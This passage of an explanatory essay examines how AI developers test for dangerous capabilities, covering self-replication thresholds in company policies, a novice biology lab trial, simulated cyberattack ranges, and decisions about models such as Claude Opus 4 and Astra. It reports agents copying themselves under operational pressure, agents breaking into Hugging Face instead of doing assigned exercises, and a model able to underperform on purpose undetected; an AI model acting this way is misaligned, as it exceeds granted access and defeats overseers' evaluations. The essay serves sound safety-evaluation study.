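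Replication is also much easier with a developer's access. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which agents manage a computer cluster and do ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load between machines. Nobody tells them to copy themselves, but they have permission to use the cluster's resources. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models in that study attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Starting another copy can be a sensible way to handle a heavy load, so this is weak evidence that models are inclined to escape. But an agent with this access doesn't need the skills in obtaining money or computers that RepliBench tests.

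In the 2024 exchange, the defender of the ARA threshold made an exception for systems with wide access to their own company's computers, and these cases support that exception.

### ARA in company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind featured self-replication prominently in early versions of their safety policies. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI have since reduced its role.

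| Policy | Role of autonomous replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | Reaching it triggers the stricter safeguards of "ASL-3", one of the company's safety levels |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A "checkpoint" that does not by itself require those safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | No longer among the ASL-3 capability thresholds |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A research category instead of a tracked one, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released |

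The earliest of these changes is hard to explain by models outgrowing the tests, because when Anthropic made ARA a checkpoint in 2024, the best models still failed important parts of replication, as RepliBench confirmed the following year. The change makes more sense if Anthropic had come to see ARA as a warning sign for other dangers rather than a main threat, a view close to the critic's in the 2024 exchange. By February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, there was also a practical reason to drop the threshold. If most new frontier models cross it, it no longer helps a company decide which of them need stricter safeguards.

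A company that gives up the threshold loses a fairly easy way to rule out several dangers at once. This matters mostly for small and open-weight models that might still fall below the threshold. For models that would cross it, the company has to test for the more dangerous abilities directly.

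## Do tests aimed at one threat measure danger better?

To test for a dangerous ability directly, a developer starts from a particular harm and works out what a model would have to contribute to it. Such a test is usually a better guide to that harm than training compute or autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). But it is still a proxy, and it covers only harms that somebody has thought of.

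### Building a threshold from a threat

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it can test for the ability and sees a plausible way the ability could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that three areas met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

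Each threshold in the weapons category names an actor. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the higher one, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering without human intervention. The actor matters because a model that is very useful to one person can be useless to another, such as an expert who doesn't need lessons in basic laboratory technique.

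Testers then list the steps between the actor and the harm. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to release. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking ability, uses "attack trees" in its cyberattack tests, *CyScenarioBench*. These trees record what each step requires and which other steps it depends on.

Some steps of an attack matter much more than others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice has an 80 percent chance of completing each of four of them but only a 5 percent chance of completing the other. The novice's chance of completing the whole attack is 0.8^4 × 0.05, or about 2 percent. A model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to about 2.6 percent, while a model that raised the chance at the hard step to 50 percent would raise it to about 20 percent. Testers should therefore identify the step that stops most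 actors and test whether the model helps them get past it.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the biosecurity experts it consulted said that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves one or more of these bottlenecks. Most of the help a model could give would come through repeated conversations during a long project. A good test would therefore examine whether the model can guide someone through weeks of setbacks. Its ability to state the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin matters little, because the formula is commonly available. Anthropic sensibly keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid encouraging misuse, but this prevents most outsiders from checking whether the company has identified the right bottlenecks.

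Testers can't watch someone build a weapon, so even a well-designed test leaves something to infer.

| Test | What testers observe | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The model's answers | Whether a novice could put the answers to use |
| Laboratory trial | Novices carrying out harmless versions of the steps | Whether they could complete a real project with their own materials and premises |
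| Simulated network | The model carrying out a whole attack | Whether real defenders would stop it |

In the product N × P × h, all three tests mainly provide evidence about P, the probability that an attempt succeeds. None of them measures how many people will try or how much harm a success would do.

### Biology: from written questions to the laboratory

Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which several major developers use, describe an experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Many include an image. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks results on the test, says the questions cover knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find by searching the web. It lists a score of 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

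Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. But experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Written questions also don't measure manual skills, such as keeping a sample free of contamination.

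To find out how much this matters, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one commonly used in gene therapy. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

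The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the control group succeeded. That difference just missed statistical significance.

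Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit, but probably not a fivefold one. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They also found that the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages monitored.

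#### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on written questions does not measure what novices can do with its help. Most participants did not become competent virologists, even with models that had outscored experts on such questions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching it.

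The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues chose its size expecting 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual success rates were low, and they calculate that the trial therefore had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A better-trained group might also have got more help from the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

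The trial also differed from a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain dangerous materials or join the tasks into one continuous project, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But a real attacker might work for a year instead of eight weeks, or start with more training.

Experts had misjudged where novices would get stuck. They expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a teacher, but more than half of the control group managed it. Molecular cloning and virus production were much harder than expected. A developer who had based a threshold on growing cells would have measured a step that stops fewer people, and might have missed a model that made the other two steps easy.

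#### Later models

Participants in the trial started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

A similar study in cybersecurity became outdated within a year. RAND, a research organisation, gave people chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025 and up to eight hours for a set of capture-the-flag exercises. The chatbots produced no statistically significant improvement, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets a model act as an agent, with models available in April 2026. It solved each exercise in under an hour with little guidance,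 and the whole set cost less than $20.

In the second study the agent did the work itself, while the chatbots in the first had only advised a person. Biology may change more slowly because an agent can't handle cells unless someone connects it to laboratory machines. However, one of the clearest failures in the biology trial was that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning. This had nothing to do with manual skill, and a better model could correct it through a chat window.

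Developers and outside testers also measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refused more than 90 percent. A refusal rate is relevant to how dangerous a product is in public use, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got around the refusals.

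### Cyber: rehearsing the whole attack

A cyberattack takes place on computers, so testers can rehearse most of it without hurting anyone. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

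With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But if it is real, it shows another weakness of testing the steps separately. If all 32 steps are necessary, equally hard and independent, a model must succeed at each step about 96.3 percent of the time to finish 30 percent of its attempts, and about 98.4 percent of the time to finish 60 percent. That improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps, although it doubles the number of successful attacks.

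A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

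#### Simulated and defended targets

In both simulations, the attacker starts with access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but that its tests can't establish whether the model could attack well-defended ones. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article about using AI for cyber defence, makes the general point that results from synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

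Even modest defences could greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Suppose defenders have a 3 percent chance of detecting and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. An attack would then escape detection about 38 percent of the time (0.97^32), and a model that succeeds in 60 percent of undefended attempts would succeed in about 23 percent. An attacker with hundreds of possible targets might still be satisfied with that. If the defenders' chance at each step were 10 percent, the model's success rate would fall to about 2 percent.

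A simulation can also understate the danger. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computation would probably do better.

### When a developer can no longer rule out a harm

A test is most useful to a developer when the result is far from the threshold. Near the threshold, the developer has to decide what to do about a model that may have crossed it.

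Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be sufficiently far below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule this out, so it released the model with the stricter protections it calls ASL-3.

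Anthropic's policy at the time required these protections if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below it. The protections included filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate questions and to add a moderate amount of computation. It could remove the protections later if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Reversible precautions with limited drawbacks are easy to justify on weak evidence, whereas cancelling the model would have been much harder to justify.

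#### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI went through a similar process in 2026 but reached a firm conclusion. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it still referred only to preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model it had placed there.

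Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system starting from an ordinary user's account.

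The designation is a claim about what Astra can do with suitable tools and access. It does not cover how likely an attack is, whether ordinary users can get the model's help with one, or whether the model would attack anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI released the model on 3 September because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The designation also generalises from a sample, since OpenAI did not test the model by attacking many critical systems.

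Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done in cooperation with OpenAI, gives a more mixed picture. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. In Irregular's browser example, the browser's main protective barrier was switched off, whereas OpenAI reports that Astra got past that barrier in OpenAI's own assessment.

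These findings are compatible if OpenAI's "hardened" is less demanding than Irregular's "fully hardened", but nobody has defined the difference precisely. Irregular's categories are also an uncertain guide to what Astra can't do, because they rest on predictions of difficulty, and Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39 percent) than of the "Medium" ones (30 percent). Still, Astra failed every "Elite" challenge, which is some evidence of a limit on its abilities.

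The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safeguards now include encrypting the model's parameters and monitoring its actions even when OpenAI's own staff use it. At first, only a small group of testers can use the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

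### What tests of one threat cost

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training it, but they can't test its abilities until they have at least a partly trained version. Later versions may be considerably more capable than the one tested.

Realistic tests are also slow and expensive, while a model's training compute can be estimated in seconds from its parameter count and number of training tokens. The biology trial scheduled 39 four-hour laboratory sessions for each of 153 people, nearly 24,000 hours in total, to make a single comparison. Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months after the last session, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models.

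OpenAI saves money by running automated tests on every model its policy covers and using expensive methods, such as laboratory studies, when it needs more evidence. As in other two-stage screening, the first stage can make mistakes. Automated tests that measure mostly written knowledge may flag a model that is of little use to novices, and if the tests leave out some other kind of help, a dangerous model may score too low to prompt a closer look.

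A test can also become too easy within months. AISI uses shorter cyber tasks to measure how long a task a model can reliably complete. By May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens for each. Sperisen and colleagues think useful cyber tests will now need active defenders. Such tests are much more expensive to build, and their results will depend on the defenders' skill.

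Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make even a sound audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when any assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that a chatbot can't complete an attack might lapse when the developer lets the chatbot run programs.

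Underperformance on purpose would make a reassuring result less reliable still, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to.

### Threats that are not on the list

Some gaps in a list of threats are deliberate. OpenAI's policy gives less attention to gradual, reversible harms and to harms that developers can't yet measure. In 2025, the company moved political persuasion out of the policy because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It also left nuclear weapons out of the group of threats it tracks closely, partly because researchers can't study them fully without classified information. These choices may be reasonable, but a policy that requires a threat to be measurable tends to favour the threats that are easiest to test, which may not be the worst.

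Other gaps become visible only after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be solving hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest of those exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, Astra still drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect result on one test may not carry over to other situations.

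The main argument for keeping broad measures such as training compute and general capability is that they don't depend on a list of threats. Many ways of causing a catastrophe would require planning, technical knowledge and the ability to recover from mistakes, so a model that is poor at all of these is unlikely to cause one, even one nobody has imagined. A broad measure can therefore give some reassurance about a weak general-purpose model that would take years to test against every conceivable threat.

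Broad measures are less useful once a model is above the threshold, because they don't show what to guard against. Anthropic could build a filter for information about biological weapons because it knew what to block. A developer worried only that a model is very capable can still protect its parameters, release it gradually and monitor its use, but can't train a filter to recognise an unknown threat.

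Narrow systems are the strongest counterexample to relying on general ability. A model trained only on protein sequences can't answer an exam question in English, so it would score zero on most general tests even if it could help someone build a weapon. Hong and colleagues describe a milder example, Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system that makes far fewer errors when analysing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. The general models in their trial often got the sequences wrong, so a tool like this might remove a bottleneck for a novice.

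A test aimed at biological threats could catch such a tool if the testers included it and tried it together with a general chatbot. Neither approach would help much with a narrow system whose danger nobody has foreseen, because it would probably score poorly on broad measures and no targeted test would exist for it.
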